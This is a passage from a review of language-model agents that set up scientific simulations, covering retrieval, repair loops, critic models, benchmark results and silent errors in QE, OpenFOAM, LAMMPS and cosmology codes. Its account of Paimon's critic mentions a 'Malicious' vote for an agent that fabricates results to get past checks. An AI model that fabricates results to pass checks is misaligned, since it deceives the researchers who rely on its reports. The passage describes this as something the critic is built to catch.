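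For Quantum ESPRESSO, the main test of retrieval used a manual rather than examples. In GENIUS, Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues organize the manual's entries into a knowledge graph, with 330 links between keywords and blocks of the input file that affect one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first converted the manual page, and the researchers checked and adjusted the result by hand. The entry for `nspin`, which switches on magnetic calculations, gives its default and the meaning of each value, and links to `tot_magnetization` with the advice to set that keyword when `nspin` is 2.

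The system uses the graph in five steps:

1. A model reads the request and extracts keywords and conditions, such as "metallic system", from a list of about 160 conditions.
2. Software collects the entries that every calculation needs, the 70% of entries that best match the keywords, and those tied to the conditions. It then adds the entries linked to any of these.
3. A model considers each collected entry and either proposes a value or drops it.
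4. Another model writes the input file from these values and a crystal structure from a database.
5. Quantum ESPRESSO runs the file. After a crash, a model picks keywords out of the error message, the software looks them up in the graph, and the writing model tries again with the entries it finds.

The search keeps 70% of the manual's entries, so the model in the third step does most of the selecting. This requires many calls but makes the system unlikely to miss a relevant keyword. In the repair loop, each writing model gets three attempts before the next model starts over from the values proposed in step three. The three writing models were DBRX, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024.

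GENIUS was tested on 295 requests from chemists and physicists who normally use other DFT programs. It produced a valid file on the first try for 42 requests (14.2%) and after repair for another 193, a total success rate of about 80%. About four in five successes therefore needed at least one error message. The repair loop uses these messages as search queries, so the repairs cannot be attributed to the messages alone.

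Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues report that models without the system produced almost no valid files, but they did not test the system with only the graph removed. They assumed that the graph multiplies the chances of a first-try success and of a repair by the same factor, γ. The success rate without the graph would then be 0.905/γ − 0.109/γ², or 56% if γ is 1.5 and 43% if γ is 2. Nobody measured γ, so these rates are hypothetical.

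The two published versions describe the same 235 successes differently. Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues use the phrase "run to completion" in the December 2025 preprint, but write in the May 2026 journal article that the files "pass early execution validation". The difference comes from a 60-second limit on each calculation. A file passed if Quantum ESPRESSO could read it and begin work without crashing in that time.

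Malformed input usually fails within seconds, so this is a reasonable test of syntax. But many of the requests were for structural relaxations, in which the program repeats the energy calculation while moving the atoms towards their most stable positions. These often take far longer than a minute, so a calculation that would have failed to converge after an hour still counted as a success. In the journal article, Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues state that the test does not show that an expert would have chosen the same settings.

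Their printed example passed such a check despite two problems, neither of which makes the program crash. The request was to relax a thin sheet of palladium disulfide with a functional called B3LYP. Judging by the file names, the resulting file combines a palladium pseudopotential made for one functional, PBE, with a sulfur pseudopotential made for another, PBEsol. (A pseudopotential is a data file that stands in for an element's inner electrons.) Most experts would avoid this inconsistency, though its effect may be small. The file also uses two layers of k-points in the direction of the empty space above the sheet, where one is enough. The extra layer roughly doubles the number of k-points for no benefit.

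### General coding agents with the tutorials on disk

By 2026 some researchers had stopped building specialized OpenFOAM agents and were using general coding agents. In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one, OpenCode, on FoamBench's 16 advanced cases. They judged nine of these cases to be close variants of tutorials, although the benchmark's creators describe the cases as unlike the tutorials.

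On those nine, they ran the same model, MiniMax-M2.1, with two sets of instructions. With the default instructions, four of the nine simulations reached the requested end time. The other set told the agent to find the most similar tutorial on the disk, copy it, change as little as possible and use the logs to fix errors. With these instructions, all nine finished, and seven had an error below 10%. The agent found its tutorials by listing folders and searching for the exact names of solvers and turbulence models.

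The failures under the default instructions suggest that tutorials and error messages help with different problems. In one run, the agent specified a type of gas mixture that the installed version did not support. The error message listed the supported type, and the agent switched to it. The agent could often make such fixes without a tutorial, but it had more trouble finding numerical settings stable enough for the simulation to finish. A working tutorial provides such settings, whereas an error message usually points to one faulty line. However, the new instructions also covered repair, and each case ran only once, so retrieval may not account for all of the improvement.

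Copying also caused errors. Xiao and colleagues tried four of the remaining cases, which involve flow around an obstacle and need a new mesh. For an off-centre cylinder, MiniMax-M2.1 found a closely related tutorial and reused its mesh without moving the cylinder to the requested position. In two other cases, the model's mesh left out the obstacle. GPT-5.2 completed all four cases whether or not it was told to search the tutorials. When told to, it searched them much more and produced a better first mesh for at least two of the obstacles.

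In *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD* (2026), Xiao, Li and colleagues used a case that an engineer had reviewed, rather than a tutorial, as the starting point. GPT-5.5, working in Codex, helped build a simulation of liquid flowing through a fuel injector. The engineer checked the first three injector shapes, including the mesh, the boundaries and the results. The agent then turned the procedure into scripts and applied it to 137 more shapes, and all 140 simulations finished. Four other models each used the stored case to simulate one shape successfully, at an estimated cost of $0.12 to $2.31.

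The reviewed case already specified the solver settings and the meshing procedure, so these agents had few technical choices to make. The researchers still had a person check the geometry and the physical assumptions.

### From finished runs to accepted results

*EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a harder benchmark, ExtFoamBench, with 100 tasks in ten families, including a car body, a rotating pump and a collapsing bubble. A result is accepted if the whole workflow finishes, the solution is numerically sound, and the requested quantities, such as a drag coefficient, agree with a reference or meet a physical condition. The researchers applied the same kind of checks to FoamBench's 126 cases.

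They compared their own agent, EasyFoam, with Foam-Agent, another OpenFOAM agent called ChatCFD, and the second version of MetaOpenFOAM. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MetaOpenFOAM 2.0*, had added separate repair loops for the simulation and the analysis of its output, and reported a pass rate of 86.9% on 13 tasks of their own. They attributed the weakest result to a poor match between the request and the stored cases. In the new comparison, all four systems used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

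| System | FoamBench: finished | FoamBench: accepted | ExtFoamBench: finished | ExtFoamBench: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 28.6% | 4.8% | 8% | 0% |
| Foam-Agent | 59.5% | 4.0% | 27% | 0% |
| ChatCFD | 34.9% | 16.7% | 13% | 0% |
| EasyFoam | 97.6% | 41.3% | 72% | 6% |

Foam-Agent finished more FoamBench cases than ChatCFD but had far fewer accepted, so ranking them by execution success would have put them in the wrong order. The comparison may disadvantage the older systems, because it used OpenFOAM 13, while earlier tests of Foam-Agent and MetaOpenFOAM used version 10. Strict error limits do not explain the zeros on ExtFoamBench, because doubling the allowed errors left all three at zero. EasyFoam had 56 results on ExtFoamBench that were numerically sound but not accepted. In 51 of them, the agent had extracted the requested quantities, but at least one disagreed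 with the reference.

EasyFoam's knowledge is in "skills", written procedures with reference notes that the agent loads when it reaches the relevant stage, such as meshing or diagnosis. Its repair loop responds to failed checks on the results as well as to crashes. On 63 FoamBench cases, the researchers removed first the repair and then the skills:

| Set-up | Finished | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General coding agent | 49 | 23 |
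| With skills | 51 | 31 |
| With skills and repair | 63 | 35 |

The skills account for only two of the 14 additional finished runs but eight of the 12 additional accepted results, and repair accounts for the rest. In the CFDLLMBench ablation, by contrast, the reviewer contributed more than retrieval to both measures. One likely reason is that the 2026 model needed less help with syntax, since it finished 78% of these cases with neither component. Unlike a tutorial file, the skills also contain advice on how to plan and check a simulation. The experiment added the components in only one order, so a different order could divide the gains differently.

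In one of these cases, a setting copied from a tutorial cut the run short. The user had asked for 500 iterations of a steady flow through a square bend, but the tutorial's `residualControl` rule stops the solver once the remaining numerical error is small enough. The solver therefore exited normally after 145 iterations, with part of the requested output missing and no error message to search for. The version without repair detected the conflict but left the file unchanged, while the full version removed the rule, reran the case and passed every check.

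Yin and colleagues also let the system revise its skills. A model studied the records of practice tasks and proposed changes, and the system kept only those that improved results on a separate set. On 57 further tasks, finished runs rose from 45 to 54 and accepted results from 18 to 27. One of the new instructions was to check how often the simulation records its output. In a convection simulation that recorded heat flow only every 50 seconds, the flow in and out seemed to differ by 1.6%, which might have led the agent to change the numerical settings. The agent instead resumed the run, recording heat flow every second, and the difference over the same period was 0.6%.

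## Why can an agent retrieve the right manual page and still set the wrong option?

The OpenFOAM agents used error messages to repair many of their mistakes, but a script can measure the wrong quantity without producing an error message. Park and colleagues studied such mistakes in Paimon's LAMMPS agent, which searches the official manual before it writes a script. Every script it submitted in their tests was free of syntax errors, but with the manual search alone, 58% to 100% of the scripts were wrong, depending on the task.

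### Three tasks with the manual at hand

The agent runs a keyword search and an embedding search over the manual and merges the rankings, and a small model picks one page from the top four. Park and colleagues gave the agent instructions for three tasks:

- record how far lithium ions move in a battery fluid, which shows how fast they diffuse
- record the heat flow in a material, from which its thermal conductivity follows
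- deposit copper atoms on a slab of tantalum nitride in which some atoms are held still, some are kept at a constant temperature and the rest move freely

The researchers then added an annotator, a second model that reads the retrieved page together with the task and adds guidance on the parts that matter. Next they added a critic, a pair of models that review the script before the agent submits it. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, and the annotator and critic ran on the larger GPT-5, both from 2025. For copper, the researchers also tried GPT-5.4, from 2026, in every role.

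| Task | Manual search only | With annotator | With annotator and critic | Same, with GPT-5.4 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium displacement | 1% | 66% | Above 66% | Not tested |
| Thermal conductivity | 42% | 72% | 95% | Not tested |
| Copper deposition | 0% | 19% | 34% | 64% |

Each figure is the share of 100 scripts (50 in the last column) that passed a list of checks, such as whether the time step is 1 fs. GPT-5 applied the checks. Three experts also ran 50 of the scripts without seeing the checks, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's on all 50.

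Park and colleagues tested no agent without the manual, so the first column does not show what the manual contributes. The annotator's gain is also hard to interpret because it combines a closer reading of the page with help from a larger model. GPT-5 might have avoided some of the errors by writing the scripts from the bare pages, but the researchers did not try this. Their test does show how often a small model makes errors with the manual available, and the three tasks failed for different reasons.

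### Subtracting the wrong drift

As atoms diffuse, the average of their squared distances from where they started, called the mean-squared displacement (MSD), grows steadily with time. The diffusion coefficient is one sixth of the slope of the MSD against time. A simulated liquid can also drift as a whole, which adds the same displacement to every atom, so the agent was instructed to remove the momentum of the whole system. LAMMPS has a separate command for that, `fix momentum`.

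The agent also found an option of the displacement command that looked relevant, and wrote something like this:

`compute 1 lithium msd com yes`

According to LAMMPS's *compute msd command*, `com yes` subtracts any drift in the centre of mass of the chosen group of atoms. Here the group is the lithium ions, not the whole liquid. Their centre of mass moves partly because the ions are diffusing, so the option removes some of the motion that the simulation is supposed to measure. If ΔR is the average displacement of the N ions, the result falls from MSD to

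MSD − |ΔR|²

For ions that move independently, |ΔR|² averages MSD/N, so the diffusion coefficient comes out too low by a fraction 1/N. A box of about 1,000 atoms, the size in Paimon's procedure note for battery fluids, holds about seven lithium ions when the fluid has one mole of lithium salt per kilogram of dimethyl carbonate, a common solvent. The error would then be about 14%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary scatter between runs.

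The error is easiest to see with a single atom. In the LAMMPS forum thread *compute msd for single oxygen atom in metal surface*, a user found that the displacement of one oxygen atom was exactly zero with `com yes`. The option had subtracted the atom's whole movement, as the formula predicts for N = 1. A respondent explained that the option is mainly for measuring diffusion in flowing liquids, a purpose the manual page omits.

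All 99 failed scripts in the first configuration misused this option. Park and colleagues think the agent confused it with the instruction to remove the system's momentum, because both concern a centre of mass. The default is `com no`, so leaving the option out would have been correct. An agent without the manual might have left it out or made the same mistake from memory. We can't tell which from the study, so the retrieved page may have made this task harder.

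With the annotator, the agent rarely made this mistake. It had the same manual page and instruction as before, but the annotator also advised it on how the page applied to the instruction. Park and colleagues argue that manuals are condensed for human readers, who fill in what the text leaves out, and that the annotator fills this in for the agent. They tested the annotator's advice on a separate task, the fracture of a material under shock, and found it correct in 187 of 190 samples.

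### Counting kinetic energy three times

The thermal conductivity task uses the Green–Kubo method. Even in a material at uniform temperature, small amounts of heat flow back and forth at random, and the conductivity depends on how large these fluctuations are and how long they last:

κ = V/(3k_BT²) × ∫⟨J(0)·J(t)⟩ dt

Here κ is the conductivity, V the volume, T the temperature, k_B Boltzmann's constant and J the heat flux, the flow of heat per unit area. The brackets mean an average over many starting times. LAMMPS computes the heat flux from sums over all atoms:

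J = (1/V) × (Σ eᵢvᵢ − Σ Sᵢvᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the energy of atom i, vᵢ its velocity and Sᵢ its stress. The energy already includes the atom's kinetic energy, as Surblys notes in *update compute heat/flux documentation*, a revision of the manual. The stress comes from a separate command, and LAMMPS's *compute stress/atom command* gives it as

S = −m v v − W

where W comes from the forces between atoms and the first term is kinetic. Putting that kinetic term into the heat flux adds m|v|²v for each atom, which is twice its kinetic energy times its velocity. Since eᵢ has already contributed the kinetic energy once, the heat flux now counts it three times.

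The keyword `virial` leaves the kinetic term out of the stress:

`compute myStress all stress/atom NULL virial`

Without `virial`, the line is still valid and the simulation still finishes. It would even be correct for other purposes, such as computing the pressure, which needs the kinetic term. None of the examples on the stress command's own page uses `virial`. The advice to use it for heat flow is in a note on LAMMPS's *compute heat/flux command* page.

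This default, which includes all terms when the command lists none, can confuse people too. In the forum thread *heat flux thermal conductivity (stress term)*, a user removed `virial` from the manual's example for solid argon, got a different conductivity, and asked whether LAMMPS sets the stress to zero when no terms are listed.

In the scripts the experts examined for this task, the missing keyword caused every silent error. The annotator raised the pass rate from 42% to 72%, and the critic raised it to 95%. The critic found that the script did not match the heat-flux page and sent it back, citing `virial`, and the agent corrected the line.

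Before the test, Park and colleagues removed the manual's example script for this calculation so that the agent could not copy it. That was a sensible way to test whether the agent understood the page, but an agent with the full manual could find the script and copy it, including the keyword. The 42% therefore probably understates how well the same agent would do in ordinary use.

### A rule on another page

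To deposit copper, a script first defines a region of space with the `region` command, then passes it to `fix deposit`, which inserts new atoms there. LAMMPS's page on `region` describes regions that move and regions that consist of everything outside a given shape. LAMMPS's *fix deposit command* rules out both, and also requires the region to lie entirely inside the simulation box. An agent that reads only the `region` page can therefore define a valid region that cannot be used for deposition.

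Park and colleagues do not name the rule their agent broke, but they report that it was on the `deposit` page and that breaking it made the simulation fail with an error. Some violations stop LAMMPS immediately. In the forum thread *About fix deposit*, a user received the error that the deposition region "extends outside simulation box", although its coordinates were inside the box as the script first defined it. The cause was probably in another line. Other violations cause a failure only later. If the box is tilted, LAMMPS compares the region with a larger upright box that encloses the tilted one, so a region that sticks out of the tilted box can pass the check. The run then fails when an inserted atom is lost.

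The annotator helped less here because it reads one page at a time, so it adds guidance to the `region` page without seeing the `deposit` page. The critic raised the pass rate to 34%, and using GPT-5.4 for every role raised it to 64%. Since the researchers replaced all the models at once, we don't know whether this gain came from better scripts, better guidance or better review.

Copper had the lowest pass rates, but its failures were less dangerous than lithium's. The experts examined five scripts from each configuration. With GPT-5.4, two of the copper scripts had loud errors and none had silent ones. In the lithium task with manual search only, all five had silent errors. An agent can see a crash and try again, but the silent errors would have given a user the wrong diffusion coefficients.

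### How the critic reviews a script

Each of the two models that make up the critic receives the agent's full history, including the instruction, the retrieved pages and the script. Each then votes for one of four labels:

| Vote | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | The agent followed the instruction and made no errors |
| Concern | Something may compromise the result |
| Reject | There is a definite error |
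| Malicious | The agent knows it has failed and is fabricating results to get past the checks |

One "malicious" vote fails the task, and one "reject" vote sends the script back with a summary of the criticism. "Concern" votes send it back only if they make up more than half of the votes, so with two models, a single "concern" vote does not stop the script.

Unlike the OpenFOAM reviewers, Paimon's critic reads the script before it runs and can compare it with the manual. But the critic is most useful when the relevant rule is in the agent's history. If the agent never retrieved the page with the rule, the critic has to rely on its training.

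*ChatAtom* (2026) describes a LAMMPS agent that avoids this problem by using all of its rules every time instead of searching for them. Its developers wrote a fixed set of conditions that a script must satisfy, and both the model that writes the script and the model that reviews it receive the whole set. The system accepts a script only when the reviewer finds no errors, and allows at most three attempts. Both models would always receive a rule such as the one about deposition regions, provided that someone had written it down. This is practical for a limited range of simulations but harder for a program with hundreds of commands.

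### Following a procedure from a paper

Park and colleagues also tested whether Paimon could carry out a whole study. A user asks for the diffusion coefficient of lithium in one of three battery solvents, and a coordinating agent retrieves a procedure note and assigns the steps to other agents. The note comes mainly from a published study of the same solvents, and the first author of that study wrote it. This is about as good a source as an agent could hope to retrieve. The procedure has five stages:

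1. Build a box of molecules with the requested salt concentration.
2. Let it settle at constant pressure, using heavy hydrogen and a 2 fs time step.
3. Restore the normal hydrogen mass and continue at 1 fs.
4. Average the density over the last 0.2 nanoseconds, find the moment when the density was closest to that average, and start a constant-volume run from there.
5. Compute the diffusion coefficient from the lithium ions' displacement in that run.

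A complete run takes about 12 hours on a graphics processor, too long to repeat hundreds of times, so the researchers replaced the simulations with stored results. At each stage they checked the agent's script or numbers. If the agent passed, it received the stored output and moved to the next stage. A run succeeded only if it passed all five checks.

The basic system succeeded in 29.7% of 300 runs. With three additions, the rate rose to 74.7%:

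- A shared file format, in which each agent describes the data it saves, raised the pass rate at stage 4 by 29.9 percentage points. Without it, the agent that analysed the simulation guessed how to read LAMMPS's log and sometimes chose the wrong moment without noticing.
- The critic raised the pass rate at stage 5 by 14.8 points. Among runs that reached this stage, the share that reported a wrong coefficient within a factor of two of the right one fell from 17.8% to 7.5%. A user would have had little reason to doubt those wrong values.
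- Records of earlier successful runs added the last 6.4 points.

The procedure note was the same throughout, so this test measures how reliably the agents carry out a good procedure once they have it. The basic system failed in about 70% of runs, even with an expert's note.

The researchers then let the models reason for longer, and the full system's success rate reached 90.0%. This figure comes from 100 runs with a single solvent, although the earlier results had differed little between solvents.

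Success rates fall as a procedure gets longer, because every stage has to succeed. A rate of 74.7% over five stages corresponds to about 94% per stage, and 90% corresponds to about 98%. At those per-stage rates, a ten-stage procedure would succeed in 56% and 81% of runs, respectively. Park and colleagues expect this effect to keep checks and a good division of work useful even as models improve. But they tested only this one calculation end to end, and they acknowledge that the test does not establish how reliable Paimon is for other materials or properties.

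### Thirty complete simulations

Finally, the researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times with real simulations, ten for each solvent. They used the longer reasoning, the shared file format and the critic, but no records of earlier runs. Of the 30 results, 22 had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent ones. The silent error rate was 13%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 30%.

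Four of the eight errors were the cases described earlier in which the agent did not extend a run despite a poor fit. The researchers counted three of these as benign because they came with a warning to the user, and the fourth as silent. The other four errors were of kinds that the stage-by-stage checks had tested for, and three of them were silent.

The diffusion coefficients fell in the same range as those in the published study, which is evidence that Paimon reproduced the study's method. It is weaker evidence that the values are right for the real liquids, because both sets of simulations used the same machine-learned force field and would share any error in it.

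For comparison, Park and colleagues gave a single GPT-5 agent the same note, along with all the tools and instructions that Paimon divides among several agents. It passed in 17 of 30 runs, with one loud error and 12 silent ones. Paimon passed in 26, if its benign errors count as passes, and made four silent errors. The difference in silent errors is probably not due to chance. The single agent made the same kinds of mistakes as Paimon, such as starting the production run from the wrong moment. In four runs it also skipped the switch to heavy hydrogen, which doubled the computer time for that stage but didn't make the result wrong.

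This comparison does not show that several agents are better than one. The single agent apparently had no critic, which may explain much of the difference. It also used only 55% as many output tokens, and Park and colleagues say it does not represent the best one agent could do. They did find its mistakes harder to trace, because someone had to read one long transcript instead of a series of short tasks.

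People also produce different results from the same instructions. Park and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison by Schappals and colleagues, in which researchers simulating the same systems got results that differed by more than statistical uncertainty could explain, partly because of choices about procedure. An agent's choices may be easier to standardize than those of separate research groups. Paimon's note specified when to extend a run, but the coordinating agent's instructions did not specify what to report if it had not extended the run. Adding that instruction could remove one source of silent errors.

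## Why can a value copied correctly from a paper be wrong in a new simulation?

Paimon's agents made mistakes while following a good procedure. An agent can also find the right paper, copy a number from it exactly and still set up the wrong simulation. The number is meaningful only with its unit, the definition of the quantity and, often, the program and other settings the researchers used. Papers tend to leave out much of this because specialists fill it in from habit.

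### A box a thousand times too small

Cosmologists simulate how gravity gathered matter into galaxies and clusters. They represent the matter as particles in a large cubic box and often take their settings from earlier papers. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *SIMAGENTS*, built agents that read such a paper and write the two input files for the program MP-Gadget. One file sets up the particles, and the other controls how they evolve and which physics the simulation includes.

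A physics agent reads only the paper and extracts settings such as box size, matter density and whether the simulation includes gas. A software agent, which reads only the manual, checks these settings for gaps and invalid entries, drafts the files and returns them to the physics agent for review. Two rounds of this exchange gave the best results.

The researchers collected 41 simulations from published papers and worked out the correct entries by hand. They compared their system with a single agent that received both the paper and the manual, and with two identical agents that each received both and discussed them. All the agents ran on GPT-4. The main score was

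F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's entries that are correct, and recall falls when required entries are missing.

| System | F1 | Wrong values per simulation | Settings for the wrong kind of simulation | Invented settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both documents | 93.6% | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Two identical agents, both documents | 95.0% | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
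| Physics agent and software agent | 98.7% | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Dividing the documents almost eliminated settings for the wrong kind of simulation, such as gas in a run that should contain only dark matter, but it only halved the number of wrong values. The system's F1 score is 98.7%, but the example in the paper needs 26 entries, so at a precision of 97.8% there is still about one wrong entry for every two simulations, and one can be enough to spoil a result.

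Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the size of the simulation box, which the source paper gives as 100 Mpc/h. A megaparsec (Mpc) is about 3.3 million light years, and h is the expansion rate of the universe in units of 100 kilometres per second per megaparsec, here 0.697. MP-Gadget expects the length in kiloparsecs, so the correct entry is `100000.0`. The faulty file has `100.0`, which makes the box a thousand times narrower, smaller than the cloud of dark matter around a single large galaxy.

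The error raises no warning because `100.0` is a valid entry. Someone who checks the file against the paper finds the same digits in both. Zhang and colleagues plot the two results side by side and the structures look completely different, but a user with only the faulty file has no correct plot for comparison. Calculating the mass per particle would expose the mistake. Both runs divide the matter in the box among 64³ particles, so each particle represents roughly 400 billion solar masses in the correct run and roughly 400 in the faulty one.

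The factor of h in a length unit is easier to miss than the prefix. If a paper gives the box size as 100 Mpc and the simulation code expects kpc/h, the correct entry at h = 0.697 is 69,700. An agent that converts only the prefix enters 100,000, which gives the box almost three times the intended volume, though the results would look ordinary.

People have the same trouble. In 2012 a user of N-GenIC, a program that prepares starting conditions for cosmological simulations, asked whether the box size should be in Mpc/h or kpc/h. Springel (2012) replied in *Re: RE: N-GenIC* that it depends on the units declared in the user's parameter file, so a manual page alone cannot settle the question. SWIFT, a newer simulation program, likewise requires users to state the size of their length unit in centimetres (*File format and basic information*).

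The SimAgents test compares ways of reading documents and does not measure whether having them helps. Every system received the full paper and manual, because the researchers judged that GPT-4 did not know the software well enough without them, and none had to search. Adding a second agent with the same two documents did not reduce wrong values, so the gain probably came from separating the documents and the roles. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a stronger model might manage both texts alone. Reading ability matters, since Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, made 3.05 value errors per simulation in the same two roles, against 0.40 for GPT-4 under the same automatic scoring.

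### A factor of two in a definition

An agent can look up a unit, but two documents may also use the same name for a quantity and define it differently. *FermiLink* (Meng, Bocanegra Vargas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a coding agent a scientific package's source code and a short guide to it. One of the packages is QuTiP, which simulates small quantum systems that exchange energy with their surroundings. An important input is the spectral density, a function that describes how strongly the surroundings act on the system at each frequency.

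Meng and colleagues had an agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex reproduce a published calculation with QuTiP. The manuscript's definition of the spectral density differed from the one in QuTiP's documentation by a factor of two, and the agent could not reproduce the calculation properly until someone identified this. Meng and colleagues credit human expertise with finding the difference. Three of them had co-written the manuscript, so they were unusually well placed to find it.

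A theorist can correctly put a factor of two either in the spectral density J or in the formulas that use it. If a paper's formulas contain 2J where the program's contain J, the program needs a J twice as large to represent the same physics. When the surroundings act only weakly on the system, it loses energy at a rate proportional to J, so an agent that copies the paper's J unchanged gets a smooth, plausible decay curve with half the correct rate.

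Retrieving more documents may not solve this, because each document is consistent with itself. The agent has to compare the two sets of formulas, and it has little reason to do that unless it suspects they differ. Meng and colleagues explain that their agent follows the package's source code, which makes it vulnerable when the code and the manuscript disagree. They rated the reproduction as only qualitative even with the correct factor, because the method converges poorly at low temperatures.

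### Why a Hubbard U does not transfer

The Hubbard U, the correction for electrons that stay close to one atom, depends on more than a unit or a factor. In its common simplified form, it adds this energy to a DFT calculation:

E = (U/2) × Σ n(1 − n)

The sum runs over the chosen orbitals, and n is each orbital's occupation, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). The added energy is zero for empty and full orbitals and largest for half-filled ones, so it raises the energy of states in which electrons spread over several atoms.

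The same U can produce different corrections because the occupations depend on how the program calculates them. Electrons in a crystal are not assigned to particular atoms, so the program compares their waves with reference shapes called projectors, and different projectors give different occupations. *Hubbard-corrected oxide formation enthalpies without adjustable parameters* (2022) explains that the DFT program VASP uses functions that are zero outside a sphere around each atom. Quantum ESPRESSO's options include the orbitals of a free atom, either unchanged or orthogonalized, meaning adjusted to remove the overlap between neighbouring atoms. If one projector gives an orbital an occupation of 0.1 and another gives 0.2, then with U = 4 eV the added energy is 0.18 eV in the first case and 0.32 eV in the second.

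Kirchner-Hall, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Extensive Benchmarking of DFT+U Calculations for Predicting Band Gaps*, measured the effect for 20 compounds. They kept the program, functional and pseudopotentials the same, changed only the projectors, and computed U from scratch for each type. Their results for titanium dioxide include the band gap, the energy an electron needs to become mobile, which is about 3 eV in experiments and 1.85 eV in DFT without U:

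| Quantity | Orthogonalized orbitals | Unchanged atomic orbitals |
|---|---|---|
| U for titanium's d electrons | 6.10 eV | 3.81 eV |
| U for oxygen's p electrons | 8.23 eV | 15.89 eV |
| Band gap with U on titanium only | 2.60 eV | 2.28 eV |
| Band gap with U on both elements | 3.95 eV | 4.96 eV |

Each calculation used a U with the projectors it came from, so these numbers don't directly measure the error from a mismatch. But if the gap rises in proportion to U, entering a U of 3.81 eV for titanium in the run with orthogonalized orbitals would lower the gap from 2.60 to about 2.3 eV, without any warning.

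Even with the same program and type of projector, U can differ between simulations. In *Comparing Hubbard parameters from linear-response theory and a Hartree-Fock-based approach*, Yang, Timrov and colleagues (2025) found that U changes with the pseudopotential, because the pseudopotential defines the projectors. Their two methods of computing U gave similar values for partly filled d shells but very different ones for nearly empty or full shells. In *First-principles Hubbard parameters with automated and reproducible workflows*, Bastonero, Malica and colleagues (2025) found that U also depends on the atom's chemical surroundings. It varied by up to 3 eV for iron and 6 eV for manganese, and typically shifted by 0.5 to 1 eV when the atom's charge state or the arrangement of its neighbours changed. A sentence such as "we used U = 4 eV for manganese" therefore leaves out most of what an agent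 needs to reuse the value.

Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous research*, gives an agent that does condensed-matter research a file of "house rules", and one of them covers this case. If a paper's U comes from a different program or different projectors, the agent must not copy it. It must instead:

1. Compute U for its own set-up with `hp.x`, a program in the Quantum ESPRESSO package, repeating the calculation until U settles, usually after two or three rounds.
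2. Run the simulation with a range of U values and find the one that reproduces the paper's main result, such as a band gap or a magnetic moment.
3. Compare the two values, choose one and record where it came from.

`hp.x`, which *HP* (2022) describes, slightly changes the potential on an atom and calculates how the occupations respond. For a single atom, the result is

U = 1/χ₀ − 1/χ

where χ is the response after the other electrons have readjusted and χ₀ the response before they do. This yields a U that matches the agent's own projectors, but the method can break down for full shells. For oxygen in tin dioxide with unchanged atomic orbitals, Kirchner-Hall and colleagues obtained a U of 95.85 eV. The resulting band gap was 15.81 eV, against a measured 3.4 eV. The second step of Huang's rule would catch an error of this size. By itself, that step has a different weakness, because tuning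 one number to match one result can hide an unrelated mistake, such as an unsuitable pseudopotential. Kirchner-Hall and colleagues also object that a U fitted to known data cannot predict anything where no data exist.

Huang added the rule after the agent failed to reproduce published results and a human had to find out why. He did not test the rule separately, so the number of errors it prevents is unknown. The agent must also use the documentation of both programs to list every setting in the paper's input files beside its equivalent in the agent's own program. In earlier sessions, the agent had made such lists, dismissed the most important difference and then spent whole sessions looking for the fault elsewhere. Settings can also disappear between the steps of a single study. According to the rules, an agent that prepares a follow-up calculation from an earlier file may drop the line with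 U. The program then runs normally but produces a band gap that is too small.

Recording a value's context would also help. Bastonero and colleagues designed a program-independent data format that stores Hubbard information together with the atomic structure.

### Agents that build force fields from papers

A force field has many parameters, and an agent that extracts one from a paper has to get all of them right. Petković, Menkovski and Calero (2025), in *Towards Fully Automated Molecular Simulations*, built agents that do this for RASPA, a program that simulates how much gas a porous material takes up. The most common formula for the force between two atoms in such simulations is the Lennard-Jones potential:

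u(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

Here r is the distance between the atoms, ε the strength of the attraction and σ the distance at which the energy is zero. Even these two numbers come in different conventions. The widely used Universal Force Field (UFF) lists the distance at which the attraction is strongest, which is 12% larger than σ, and gives energies in kilocalories per mole. RASPA expects σ, and energies in kelvin. UFF's entry for carbon, 3.851 Å and 0.105 kcal/mol, therefore becomes 3.431 Å and 52.8 K in a RASPA file. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

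One agent searches for papers and downloads them, a second reads them and writes down the parameters, and a third turns these notes into RASPA files. The first two ran on GPT-5-mini, and the third and most of the other agents ran on GPT-5. The researchers tested the extraction on six published force fields, five times each. They scored it by dividing the number of parameters in both the extracted and correct sets by the number in either.

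No parameter was missing altogether. Two force fields had perfect scores in all five runs, and three others scored between 0.90 and 0.96. For TraPPE-zeo, one of these three, the agents added an interaction that does not exist. The lowest score was 0.67, for EPM2, a carbon dioxide model. The agents copied all its numbers correctly but assigned some to the wrong pairs of atoms because the table in the paper has an unusual layout. That file would have passed a check that each number appears somewhere in the paper.

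A second team of agents sets up simulations from a library of force fields and example files. Petković and colleagues gave it six tasks, five times each, with one or three gases and up to 500 materials. Of the 30 set-ups, 29 ran and 27 did what the task required. One did not run because the agents had not copied the files that describe the materials. In one of the two that ran but failed the task, the gas molecules could not move, and in the other the agents simulated a mixture of three gases instead of each gas separately.

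*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) reports that the program RASPA can return a success code after a fatal input error. To confirm that a simulation had run, the study's researchers also checked that the expected output files existed.

In a combined test, the agents extracted a 2009 force field for carbon dioxide in zeolites (porous minerals) and prepared a simulation with it. As a careful extraction should, their notes included the electric charges, the method for long-range electrical forces, the mobile sodium ions and the cutoff (the distance beyond which the program ignores the Lennard-Jones force). But Calero, one of the three researchers, had co-written the 2009 paper, and the system's library already contained that force field, so this was an easier case than an unfamiliar paper.

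### Why force fields cannot be mixed freely

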